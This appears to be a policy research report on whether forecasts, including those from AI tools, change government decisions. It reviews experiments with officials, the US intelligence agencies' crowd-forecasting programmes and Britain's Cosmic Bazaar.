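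Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what effect a policy would have. Suppose governments usually require companies to test new AI models only after a series of cyberattacks. Attacks might then be more common in countries with a testing rule than in those without one, even if the rule prevents some attacks. A tool could correctly forecast more attacks in countries with the rule, and a minister could wrongly conclude that the rule was harmful.

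One remedy is to make separate forecasts for countries with the same number of recent attacks, and then do the same for every other important difference between them. Ten such factors with two possible values each would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a team of people but feasible for AI. At least one company already tries something similar, though Alexander knows of no studies showing how well it works. Researchers at the institute are using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, to measure how well AI answers causal questions. They can reload a saved game, change a single choice and play on many times to see its true effect. The real world is harder to predict than a game, but the experiment could at least show how much worse AI is at causal questions than at ordinary ones.

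### The pace of AI itself

The proposal depends especially on forecasts of AI progress, and forecasters have a poor record of predicting it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the AI advances that later happened an average chance of only 9.7%, and experts in the field gave them 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, an online summary of the institute's work. One of those advances was an AI system reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

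These averages cover only a few questions about one technology, so the errors are closely related and are weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be. But similar errors have continued. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a February 2026 survey of the institute's expert panel, which includes AI scientists, economists and superforecasters. The superforecasters were the most optimistic group about automated forecasting. Their median prediction was that AI would beat their ForecastBench score by 2028, but AI had roughly matched it by July.

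AI forecasters have made the same mistake. Alexander writes that in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. Live Science reported that in September OpenAI published an AI solution to the problem about the equations of fluid flow. This fits the pattern, though a single surprise does not prove that 5% was unreasonable, since events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in 20. Some experts still doubt that forecasting AI is a special problem.

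A likely cause is that good forecasters usually start from what happened in similar cases and assume that little will change. This works well on other subjects, and Metaculus reminds its own bots in their prompt that "the world changes slowly most of the time". In the spring tournament, 67% of the yes/no questions did resolve as "no". But when AI is improving quickly, the same caution produces forecasts that are too low. A minister could correct for this by raising any forecast of AI progress, but it is unclear from past errors how large the correction should be. Suppose a policy is worthwhile only if the probability is above 20%. A minister who raises a 5% forecast to 10% would still reject the policy, which would be a mistake if the right figure were 30%.

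## Do policymakers change course when they are shown evidence?

A minister with an accurate forecast still has to believe it and act on it. Economists and political scientists have tested how officials respond to evidence, often by choosing at random who receives it and comparing what the two groups do afterwards. Nearly all of these experiments use studies of whether a policy works rather than forecasts, but the two are closely related. If reminder letters raised tax payments by 12% elsewhere, that result is a rough conditional forecast for a city that has never sent any.

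### Mayors in Brazil

The best evidence that information can change policy comes from *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), which reports two experiments in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Brazilian mayors are directly elected and have considerable power over local policy, so they resemble heads of government more than most participants in experiments do.

The first experiment measured whether officials wanted evidence and believed it. In it, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then bid for the results of a real study, using tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. They bid an average of 45 of their 100 tickets, according to *Informing Policy with Research in Brazil*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials. Hjort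 and colleagues put the value of that bid at about $36.

On average, officials who saw a result moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it. Someone who expected a gain of 10 points and saw a study that found 4 would typically have moved to about 8. About a quarter of the officials did not change their estimates at all. On average, officials were no more receptive to good news about the programme than to bad news, and no more receptive to findings that supported their existing view than to findings that contradicted it. They gave more weight to larger studies, but the extra weight was probably less than the difference in size justified.

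The second experiment measured what mayors did. In 2016, the researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors attending a national convention and invited them to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter explained the findings of several studies on the letters, and the mayors left with a short written brief. Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. Among municipalities whose mayors had not been invited, 32% were sending reminders. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality sent them by about 10 percentage points.

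That is a large effect for 45 minutes, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. Only 38% of the invited mayors came, so it took roughly 26 invitations to produce one extra adoption. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked just as well. However, mayors and their tax officials still had more accurate beliefs about the letters more than a year later, which suggests that the evidence mattered.

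### What US cities did with their own trials

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) reports a less encouraging result from the United States. It followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services. Each trial tested a small change to a letter or email, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid traffic fine. The follow-up recorded officials' real decisions, although it was not an experiment on them. The conditions looked ideal because the changes were cheap, city staff had helped to design them, and the evidence came from each city's own residents.

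Two to six years later, the cities were using the tested version in only 27% of cases. The trial results made surprisingly little difference. Cities kept 30% of the versions that had clearly worked and 25% of those that had apparently done worse than the alternative. They kept 38% of the versions with the largest effects and 17% of those with the smallest, but with so few trials that gap could be due to chance.

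Whether a city had already been sending the letter before the trial best predicted whether it kept the new version. Cities kept it in 14 of 21 cases (67%) when they had already been sending the letter, but in only 6 of 52 cases (12%) when the trial had introduced it. In the remaining cases where the letter was new, they usually sent nothing. Academics and behavioural specialists had predicted a gap of only 11 percentage points.

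DellaVigna and colleagues think organisational inertia is the main obstacle to cities adopting successful changes. Rewording a letter is easy when sending it is already part of somebody's job, but a new letter needs staff and a routine. When the researchers asked city employees what would most help them adopt successful changes, the employees ranked having their leaders make it a priority near the top, and stronger evidence and simple reminders at the bottom.

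This may help explain why the session in Brazil worked, since it gave the evidence to the person who sets the priorities. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and also found signs that the information had more effect in municipalities that were already sending taxpayers some kind of message. A good forecast lacks both advantages if it goes to an analyst who doesn't set priorities, in a ministry with no process for using it.

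### Can officials tell good evidence from bad?

An accurate tool is more useful if officials trust it more than they would trust an inaccurate one, and the experiments on this are worrying. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied about 400 people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank events, who divided money between programmes such as cash transfers and school meals. According to Hjort and colleagues' summary, participants paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were and responded more to good news than to bad, which left them too optimistic. The second bias did not appear in the Brazilian experiment, so it may depend on the setting.

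*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026), a larger survey experiment, found that officials hardly distinguish between research methods. In November 2025, 1,713 employees of US cities and counties compared pairs of imaginary programmes, each described by up to 15 randomly varied facts, including cost, results and local politics. The table shows how much some of these facts changed the chance that an official would recommend a programme.

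| Difference between programmes | Change in chance of recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 percentage points |
| Favourable politics instead of unfavourable | +8.9 points |
| Low cost instead of high | +5.7 points |
| Randomised experiment instead of a focus group | +2.2 points (could be chance) |

Officials assumed that programmes with large effects had better research behind them. If ministers behave the same way, a tool that confidently reports a dramatic number could influence them more than a more accurate tool that reports a modest one. The survey's main weakness is that only 0.7% of the people invited took part, and 2.5% of participants were elected officials.

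Wording also mattered. Officials were over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they saw the effect as a percentage change instead of a change in percentage points. If a minister's tool estimates that an outside test would cut the chance of a major cyberattack from 8% to 3%, it could report a fall of five percentage points or a fall of more than 60%. Both are correct, but the second would probably win more support, so whoever designs the tool has some influence over the decision.

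Training might make policymakers more responsive to evidence. In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) randomly assigned Pakistani deputy ministers who were just entering service to either a course on telling cause from correlation or a similar course based on a self-help book. Each official then chose between a school deworming programme and new computer labs, read a summary of a randomised trial that favoured deworming, and chose again. The share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80% among those who had taken the first course, but did not change among the others. The choice was part of an exercise, though the government was considering both policies at the time.

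In *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, Pereira and Zelizer (2026) gave 150 elected local politicians in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom a two-hour course on either using evidence or citizens' assemblies. The evidence course improved their grasp of statistics and made them willing to pay more for evidence, but political constraints still shaped how they used it.

### The closest test of a decision-support tool

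Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested something much more like the tools in this proposal. The study involved 192 US federal employees from 22 agencies, according to a government account of it, the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. Each employee read descriptions of six imaginary programmes and gave the highest cost at which they would support funding each one. The descriptions varied at random in how many people the programme reached, how long its effects lasted and whether it achieved the final goal or only a step towards it.

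If one programme does twice as much good as another, a person who cares only about impact should be willing to pay twice as much for it. These officials were willing to pay only about 26% more. (In the researchers' terms, the elasticity of value with respect to impact was 0.33, and 2 to the power of 0.33 is about 1.26.)

Toma and Bell then tried two simple aids. One showed two similar programmes side by side. The other was a calculator that converted a programme's total cost into a yearly cost per person helped. Officials could have had the same facts about each programme without the aids.

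| What officials saw | Elasticity | Extra they would pay for double the impact |
|---|---|---|
| One programme at a time | 0.33 | 26% |
| With the calculator | 0.53 | 44% |
| Two programmes side by side | 0.59 | 51% |

The two aids also worked on a sample of 500 members of the American public, who started out less sensitive to impact than the officials. Showing them both aids together roughly doubled the improvement.

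This is good evidence for one part of the proposal. Officials were ignoring some of the information they already had because it was hard to use, and a little arithmetic helped. An AI tool could do that arithmetic for almost any decision within seconds, and could compare options that nobody had thought to compare. The minister's tool already uses the first decision aid when it shows 8% and 3% together.

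But the programmes were imaginary and no real money was at stake. Officials may also have had good reasons to value a programme beyond its measured impact, so a higher elasticity is not always better. The aids also make people more sensitive to whatever numbers they see, so if the 3% is wrong, a clearer comparison will make the minister more likely to act on the mistake.

### Trials of AI tools

Trials that give policymakers an AI tool are just beginning. In *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, a trial registered in June 2026, de Silva and colleagues (2026) plan to give 30 Sri Lankan officials a system that searches government documents and evaluation reports, summarises them and links each finding to its source. Another 30 will go without it. The system is due to run until September 2027, and the researchers will examine the officials' attitudes and habits as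 well as the policy documents they write.

The trial has so few people that it can reliably detect only a large effect. On the main questionnaire, the average official with the tool would have to score higher than about 77% of those without it. A smaller benefit could still be worth having, so failing to find a clear effect would not show that the tool was useless.

Other studies give some idea of whether officials would accept such tools. In *GenAI*, Burlacu asked 813 Italian policymakers to choose between research summaries that differed in cost, delivery time and who had produced them. They strongly disliked summaries made entirely by AI, even when these were cheaper and faster. But they preferred expert-reviewed AI summaries to those written by experts alone, and were more accepting when told that the AI model had been validated for the task. These are stated preferences, and people may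 be less particular when they have a deadline.

Accurate help does not guarantee continued use either. *Helping the Helpers*, an evaluation of a chatbot for US public benefits caseworkers, found that it improved their accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. Yet use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. Caseworkers apply rules rather than make them, so these results are weak evidence of how a minister would decide.

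### Do these results carry over to AI policy?

The reminder letters that Brazilian mayors adopted were an unusually easy policy to introduce. Hjort and colleagues chose them partly for that reason, and warn that a change of belief may not lead so readily to action when a policy is expensive, technically demanding or politically sensitive. Most of the changes US cities tested were also easy, and had cleared any political obstacles before the trials began. A rule that AI companies must pass an outside test before releasing a model would be much harder to adopt.

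| | Reminder letters | Compulsory testing of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Small | Delays for companies, and skilled staff for the regulator |
| Who can adopt it | The mayor | Usually a legislature or several ministries |
| Likely opponents | None obvious | Companies, and officials worried about foreign competition |
| Evidence | Several studies of the same policy | Forecasts and a few loosely similar cases |
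| Sign of success | More tax paid on time | A disaster that does not happen |

Each of these differences makes evidence less likely to change the decision. A new testing regime is also more like the new letters, which US cities usually dropped, than the old letters, which they improved. None of these experiments gave officials a probability for a rare disaster, which may be harder to act on than a finding that letters raise revenue.

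An experiment in Pakistan provides direct evidence that opposition matters in AI policy. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024), in *AI Education as State Capacity*, randomly assigned senior officials to workshops about AI. The workshops made them more willing to adopt AI and increased the money they allocated to digitisation. But the researchers also randomly exposed some of the officials to activism about AI fairness, which reduced both their willingness and the money they allocated. A minister deciding on a testing rule would hear from far more people than these officials did, and many would bring their own forecasts.

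The same experiment is also one of the better reasons for optimism, because it concerned AI, involved senior officials in a country of 240 million people, and changed how they allocated funds. The workshops were training, not a forecasting tool, but they show that officials' views on AI can change. In theory, people who are unsure of their views should respond more to new evidence, and many officials are probably less sure about AI than Brazilian mayors were about education.

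Many AI decisions also resemble the letters more than the testing rule does. The head of a government testing team may have to choose which dangers to examine first, or what to ask companies on an existing incident form. One official can often make that choice without a new law, and few outsiders will object. A forecasting tool is much more likely to influence decisions like these, and some of them matter. If the team tests for cyberattacks six months earlier, it may find a weakness while there is still time to fix it.

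The larger decisions matter more, so changing one could justify many failed attempts. One success for every 26 mayors invited is a good result in a country with 5,570 municipalities, but few governments have much power over frontier AI companies. Even at the Brazilian success rate, offering four governments evidence on one decision each would have only about a 15% chance of changing any of those decisions, assuming the governments decide independently.

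The Brazilian result also allows a rough check on the invented chain of probabilities at the start of this report. That chain assumed a 70% chance that decision-makers believe the tool and a 60% chance that they then change the decision, or 42% for both. In Brazil, about 68% of municipalities would not have been sending reminders without the session. Attending it raised the share sending them by about 10 percentage points, which means it persuaded roughly 15% of that group. Replacing 42% with 15% lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds from 14% to 5%. Reminders are a cheap policy with no obvious opponents, so the figure for a contested AI rule would probably be lower still.

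## Why did US intelligence agencies not adopt crowd forecasts that worked?

From 2010, American intelligence agencies funded two crowd forecasting programmes, one with volunteers from the public and one on a classified network. Thousands of people took part, and many of their probability forecasts were impressively accurate. The agencies had about ten years to get used to these forecasts, but hardly any reached the reports that officials read.

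### The ACE tournament

IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, funds research that might help the US intelligence agencies. In 2010 it began the Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme (ACE) to find better ways of collecting and combining people's forecasts. IARPA's stated aims in *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* included improving both ordinary and conditional forecasts.

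*The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, describes ACE as a tournament between five research teams. The teams recruited thousands of volunteers, who answered about 100 questions a year on political, economic and social events, such as how long a leader would stay in power. Every day, each team sent its combined forecasts to an independent evaluator, who calculated their Brier scores once the outcomes were known. The evaluator also scored the simple average of a control group's forecasts. IARPA wanted the teams to beat that average by more than 50%.

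The Good Judgment Project, a team led by Barbara Mellers and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, beat the control group by 60% in its first year and 78% in its second, according to Tetlock's figures in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. If the control group's average Brier score was 0.20, the team's would have been 0.08 in the first year and 0.044 in the second (lower is better). After two years, the team's improvement was larger than those of the other four teams combined, and it was the only team that IARPA kept.

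Its methods were fairly simple. A one-hour online class taught volunteers to avoid common errors of judgement, which made them about 10% more accurate. Many then worked in teams, and teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals. The researchers also tracked everyone's results, named the top 2% each year "superforecasters" and put them in teams together.

Finally, a formula combined the forecasts, giving more weight to people with better records. It then pushed the result away from 50%, so that an average of 70% might become 90% if the most accurate forecasters leaned that way. It did this because each person has only part of the evidence and is therefore cautious. A group that pooled everything it knew would often be more confident than its average member.

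Eva Chen, who worked for one of the losing teams before joining Good Judgment, told Popular Science that her old team had concentrated on sophisticated algorithms (*How a US intelligence program created a team of 'Superforecasters'*). Good Judgment had worked on its forecasters first. It also had unusually committed volunteers. About 60% had graduate degrees, and many spent dozens of hours a week on forecasting for a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards. Four of the five teams had trouble recruiting and keeping enough volunteers, and an agency could not count on finding such committed people among its own busy staff.

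### Did amateurs beat analysts who had secret intelligence?

People often cite ACE as proof that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. David Ignatius made the claim famous in a November 2013 *Washington Post* column. He wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average analyst who could read intercepted messages.

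The best data come from a study in which Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues compared Good Judgment's forecasts with those of the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where analysts traded on a classified network. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives of the company that grew out of the Good Judgment project, report that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market on 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. But they acknowledge that the method combined forecasts from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, so the study did not test superforecasters on their own. When Ignatius's column appeared, fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed, and it is unclear what data he had seen.

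How people combined their forecasts also mattered a great deal. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review by the research consultancy Arb, draws three comparisons from Goldstein's study.

| How Good Judgment combined its volunteers' forecasts | Accuracy compared with the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Best weighted formula | 34.7% better |
| Prediction market | About the same |
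| Simple average | Notably worse |

When both groups used a market, the public volunteers and the analysts did about equally well. The volunteers did better only when a better formula combined their forecasts. Goldstein and colleagues chose that formula after seeing the results, which might exaggerate its lead. However, several other Good Judgment formulas came within 2% of it.

The analysts in the market may not have been experts on the questions they were trading on, either. In a comment on Arb's review, Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on government forecasting, pointed out that analysts tend to specialise. A specialist in the politics of the Horn of Africa might have been trading on the price of the rouble, perhaps as a break from work.

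The study therefore shows that a good formula and a public crowd can beat a classified market, not that amateurs know more than analysts. This should have interested the agencies more than a finding that amateurs knew more, because they could have applied the same formula to forecasts by their own analysts, who also had secret evidence.

### The classified market

IARPA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, launched the prediction market in 2010. Analysts traded with points because real money might have created conflicts of interest. The market attracted about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people.

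The prediction market's accuracy advantage over ordinary intelligence reports is less certain than its supporters suggest. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) examined 99 forecasts from 41 highly regarded reports. Most reports expressed their forecasts in words, for example as a warning that fighting between two groups could not be ruled out. The researchers turned such passages into questions for the market, such as whether, before a certain date, a clash would kill at least 100 people within a week. Five experienced analysts who did not use the market then read the reports and estimated the probabilities the reports implied.

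On average, the market's probabilities were 0.114 closer to the truth than those implied by the reports. If a report implied a 60% chance of something that then happened, the market's probability would typically have been about 71%.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell…*, argued that the comparison revealed more about the five readers than about the reports. The readers had given their own forecasts before opening each report, and those whose own forecasts were poor made the reports look poor too. Across the five readers, the correlation between the two scores was 0.98. The readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's.

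| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Classified market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts, after reading the report | 0.150 |

The readers appear to have beaten the market after reading the reports, though that lead could be chance. Market participants also had the advantage of choosing which questions to answer, and when. Mandel concluded that the study could neither confirm nor rule out a benefit from the market, and called for a direct trial in which analysts would answer the same questions using different methods.

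This criticism weakens the case for the market, but it also reveals a problem with the reports. Policymakers also have to infer probabilities from phrases such as "cannot rule out". If five experienced analysts found that harder than making their own forecasts, a busy minister would probably struggle too.

The market also ran on a classified network, which kept out most potential traders, and prices respond quickly to news only if enough people trade. ACE had found that polls were more accurate than markets when a good formula combined the forecasts, and polls are easier to use. Yet the agencies ran the market for a decade and never put such polls into regular use.

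To continue, the market needed an office to take it over from the researchers. The National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for all the agencies, accepted it at first but later handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside their mission of developing new methods, and the market's funding ran out in 2020.

One participant estimated that finished intelligence reports cited the market 10 to 20 times during its lifetime, or once for every 9,500 to 19,000 forecasts. Even if that estimate is several times too low, the market had little influence on what officials read.

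### What 25 insiders said

The estimate comes from *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022), the most direct study of why the forecasts went unused. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the researchers interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the market or ACE. The interviewees ranged from a regional analyst to a National Security Advisor, and half had worked in government for at least 12 years.

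Samotin and colleagues took five possible explanations from earlier research on technology, risk and bureaucracy. They asked each person how to get a new crowd forecasting project past the research stage, and recorded which explanations the answer supported. Answers supported 1.8 explanations on average.

| Explanation | People who raised it | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 (60%) | Analysts had nothing to gain from using the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them |
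| Lack of interest | 14 (56%) | Decision-makers did not see how a probability would help them act |
| Doubts about efficacy | 12 (48%) | Few people knew how accurate the forecasts were |
| Difficulty of use | 2 (8%) | Analysts had no time to try a new platform |
| Lack of transparency | 2 (8%) | People distrusted a method they did not understand |

The gap between the top three explanations and the bottom two is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the order of the top three could easily be.

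The first bureaucratic problem was that no agency had the job of introducing new analytic methods across the whole intelligence community. One interviewee said that "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible". Analysts focused on the reports their own offices expected, and the market's forecasts were awkward to cite under the rules for documenting evidence.

Some analysts also had reasons to dislike the forecasts. The market gave no extra weight to seniority, so it threatened people who had spent their careers building a reputation as experts. It created a record of who had been wrong. One interviewee thought mid-level officials would be "very apprehensive" about this record, and others described managers as afraid to take risks with new methods.

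This fear fits what other researchers have found. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, noted that the US intelligence agencies did not systematically check the accuracy of their estimates. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, reported that many people in the agencies resisted scientific measurement and preferred to have colleagues review their work critically. An agency that does not know its own error rate cannot tell whether a new method improves on it. (Analysts may also face pressure over what they conclude, which is a separate problem.)

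The interviewees who described a lack of interest mostly meant policymakers. One argued that most major foreign policy choices do not depend on whether an event has a 20% or 40% chance of happening. Another thought that the forecasters had made intelligence "more accurate rather than more useful" by choosing questions that were easy to score.

Steven Rieber, who managed ACE, gave Popular Science an example of the difficulty. An official threat assessment had predicted that "friction will grow" as China increased its military activity around Taiwan. Policymakers care about that prediction, but nobody can score it without deciding what counts as friction and how much growth would be enough. A question about the number of military flights by a certain date is easy to score, but the answer may not tell policymakers what they wanted to know.

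Doubts about whether the market worked came partly from ignorance. One analyst had assumed it was a pastime for bored colleagues. People also tend to rate secret information above public information of the same quality, which would make a public forecast less convincing to an analyst with access to secrets. But some scepticism was reasonable, because the study that compared the market with ordinary reports had weaknesses.

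### A champion or a rule?

To overcome the lack of interest, interviewees most often suggested finding a senior official to champion the crowd's forecasts. If a high-ranking official asked to see the forecasts, analysts would have a reason to provide them. One interviewee suggested putting some in the President's Daily Brief, the president's intelligence summary, because other offices would then want the same attention for their own work. Another thought a few stories of forecasts helping a senior official would persuade more analysts than any rigorous study of accuracy.

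Samotin and colleagues concluded that policymakers' lack of interest was probably the most fundamental problem, since a champion among them could also solve much of the bureaucratic problem. The US city employees also wanted their leaders' backing more than better evidence. But a champion may leave office, and their successor may not care about forecasts.

A rule that analysts must mention relevant crowd forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement with them could last longer. The researchers asked all 25 people whether there should be such a rule, and 15 said yes. Some thought nothing weaker would get analysts to use the forecasts, and one argued that making disagreements visible would stop more senior people from picking only the evidence they liked. Opponents expected analysts to treat the rule as a formality, or to resent it so much that they resisted forecasting altogether.

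There was more agreement about where to put a new platform. Ten people named the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and eight named the National Intelligence Council, which had previously given up the market. Everyone supported inviting allies to take part. Of the 18 who had a view on secrecy, nine wanted only an unclassified platform, three wanted only a classified one, and six wanted both.

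The study is informative, but it can't settle what caused the failure. Samotin and colleagues acknowledge three main limits:

- They found most of the interviewees through forecasting projects or their own research contacts, so the group is probably not typical of intelligence professionals.
- They started with five explanations and could have missed others, although they also looked for suggestions that did not fit.
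- They recorded what people believed had gone wrong, and those people could be mistaken.

The main question was also about how a future project could succeed, which is not quite the same as why the last one failed. The researchers counted a call for a champion as a sign of lack of interest, so the 56% includes people who may have had no complaint about probabilities. The study covers only programmes that failed to catch on, so it cannot show that a champion would have saved them. The researchers suggest comparing these programmes with Cosmic Bazaar, the British government's platform. Friedman and Horowitz had both published research with Good Judgment's leaders, so they may have been more inclined than an outsider to blame the agencies instead of the forecasts.

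### Attempts to try again

IARPA continued to fund research, including its Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which tested systems that combined human forecasters with machines. In 2019, while the competition was still running, Mandel described a "yawning gap" between the results of such programmes and how analysts worked.

The National Intelligence Council then decided to try crowd forecasting again. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, June 2022) reported that the council had recently announced a new pilot of a forecasting platform. In the same month, Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published advice that addressed several of the earlier mistakes. It recommended using a poll instead of a market, basing the platform in a central office, and adopting guidelines that would make probabilities a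 normal part of analysts' work.

Another forecasting project began outside the intelligence agencies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology ran a public platform called Foretell, which became INFER at the University of Maryland. INFER aimed to give government users early warnings, risk estimates and help deciding where to spend money. In February 2024 it moved to RAND, a large policy research organisation with close ties to the US government, and became the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

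The project was now based at a respected institution and had access to officials. *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* reported 32,565 forecasts for the year on 124 questions. Some were for studies of Russian propaganda in Germany and of China's ability to make advanced chipmaking equipment. Others were for an unnamed US government client that wanted to understand unlikely but serious events in places such as Syria and the South China Sea. RAND expected the forecasts to inform research and raise awareness among decision-makers, but did not name any decision they had changed.

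In May 2025, RAND still hoped that its Forecasting Initiative would become the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions. By December 2026 the initiative had closed, leaving a read-only archive of 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people, about the same size as the classified market. RAND's closing notice does not explain the decision, so we can't conclude from it that officials had rejected the forecasts. But the initiative was the second platform to attract a large crowd without becoming a permanent part of how the government works.

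Recent proposals focus more on the people meant to use the forecasts. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists memo for the administration that took office in 2025, blamed "internal politics" for much of the earlier failure. It proposed that decision-makers help write the questions, receive the forecasts in their regular briefings, and later review whether the forecasts had affected their decisions. It also urged the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to "resume" its work on crowd forecasting, which suggests that the 2022 pilot had not led to a lasting programme.

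The memo opens with an argument from RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, that because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions of dollars, making forecasts about such strategies one percentage point more accurate would be worth tens of billions. But the extra accuracy would have saved nothing if leaders would have gone to war anyway.

Two other projects try to fit forecasting into work that people already do. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a method from RAND and Metaculus, brings forecasters together with subject experts and the people who need the answer, and uses AI to break a broad question into smaller ones. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends that analysts add forecasts to familiar exercises such as scenario planning. This should provoke less resistance than a rival system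 would, but analysts could still ignore the forecasts, as they did before.

### Would an AI forecaster do better?

AI removes several of the practical difficulties. It does not need thousands of volunteers or enough traders to keep a market active, so a small office could run it on a classified network if a good enough model were available there. It is also fast and cheap, and it can turn a vague question about "friction" into a measurable one and explain its answers.

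However, these improvements mostly address the complaints that insiders made least often. Only two of the 25 mentioned difficulty of use, and only two mentioned a lack of transparency. Those figures probably understate the value of explaining a forecast. When asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most people wanted to know about the method, and some wanted the evidence or the forecasters' past results. One said that policymakers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it. The market and ACE had not systematically collected that reasoning.

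Users of RAND's platform wrote 183,752 rationales, about nine for every ten forecasts, but the project still ended. A lack of written reasons was clearly not the only obstacle. An AI system could turn thousands of rationales into a short, readable argument, which might help.

Popular Science described an IARPA programme called REASON, also under Rieber, that would use AI to make instant suggestions to analysts while they work. Analysts could accept the help privately and still write the report, so this kind of tool is less threatening than a public scoreboard. But if the suggestions improve only the analysts' prose, policymakers may never see a probability.

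Other barriers would remain. An agency would still need an office to pay for the system, maintain it and take the blame for its mistakes. Analysts would still worry about their records, and AI could make that worse. It took five experienced analysts to estimate the probabilities implied by 41 reports, but an AI system could do the same for every report an agency has written and score the results. Agencies would finally learn how accurate they are, which many analysts fear.

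Policymakers can use an AI tool themselves, which may be the biggest difference from the classified market, whose forecasts normally reached them only through an analyst's report. An official can ask the tool a question just before a meeting without waiting for the intelligence agencies to adopt anything. The official would lose the analyst's knowledge and access to secrets, and someone who sees no use for probabilities will not ask. But if a senior official regularly checked the tool's forecasts and asked analysts why their reports disagreed, the analysts would have a strong reason to check the forecasts too.

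## Has forecasting changed decisions elsewhere?

The classified market may have failed for reasons specific to American intelligence agencies. Other governments and some large companies have tried crowd forecasting, and a few of them avoided the mistakes the American insiders described. Still, it is hard to find a decision that a forecast demonstrably changed. In 2026 forecasters began to argue openly about this, shortly after one of their main funders closed its forecasting fund.

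### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar

The British government opened a forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar in April 2020. Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies use it to estimate the chance of events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by a certain date, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). Other questions have covered Arctic sea ice and Covid-19 rates. Participants may use only public information, and the site ranks them by accuracy. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* reports that the government particularly wanted long-range forecasts on subjects that get less attention during crises.

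In the first year, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts, or only about eight each. Around 200 took part regularly in a given month. INFER (2023), the American project that later moved to RAND, reported that the platform had 2,000 forecasters by February 2023.

Unlike the American market, Cosmic Bazaar has a permanent owner. It is run by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who is also responsible for the standards of more than 1,700 intelligence analysts across the British government. The Joint Intelligence Organisation lists crowd forecasting among the projects that this official's team leads. Analysts can therefore ask the office that sets their standards whether a crowd forecast is acceptable evidence.

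Much less is known about what the forecasts have achieved. Ciocca and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the platform had shown "amazing results", but they were referring to how many parts of government used it, and they named no decision that it had changed. When Cosmic Bazaar and INFER agreed in 2023 to compare their crowds' answers to the same questions about biofuels, AI and the future of the internet, an INFER researcher said that both platforms had already had a positive effect on policy, but gave no example.

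The lack of examples is only weak evidence that Cosmic Bazaar has failed, because governments rarely publish how intelligence influenced a decision. But high participation isn't evidence of influence. The classified American market attracted 4,300 people, more than twice as many as Cosmic Bazaar had in 2023, but intelligence reports hardly ever cited it.

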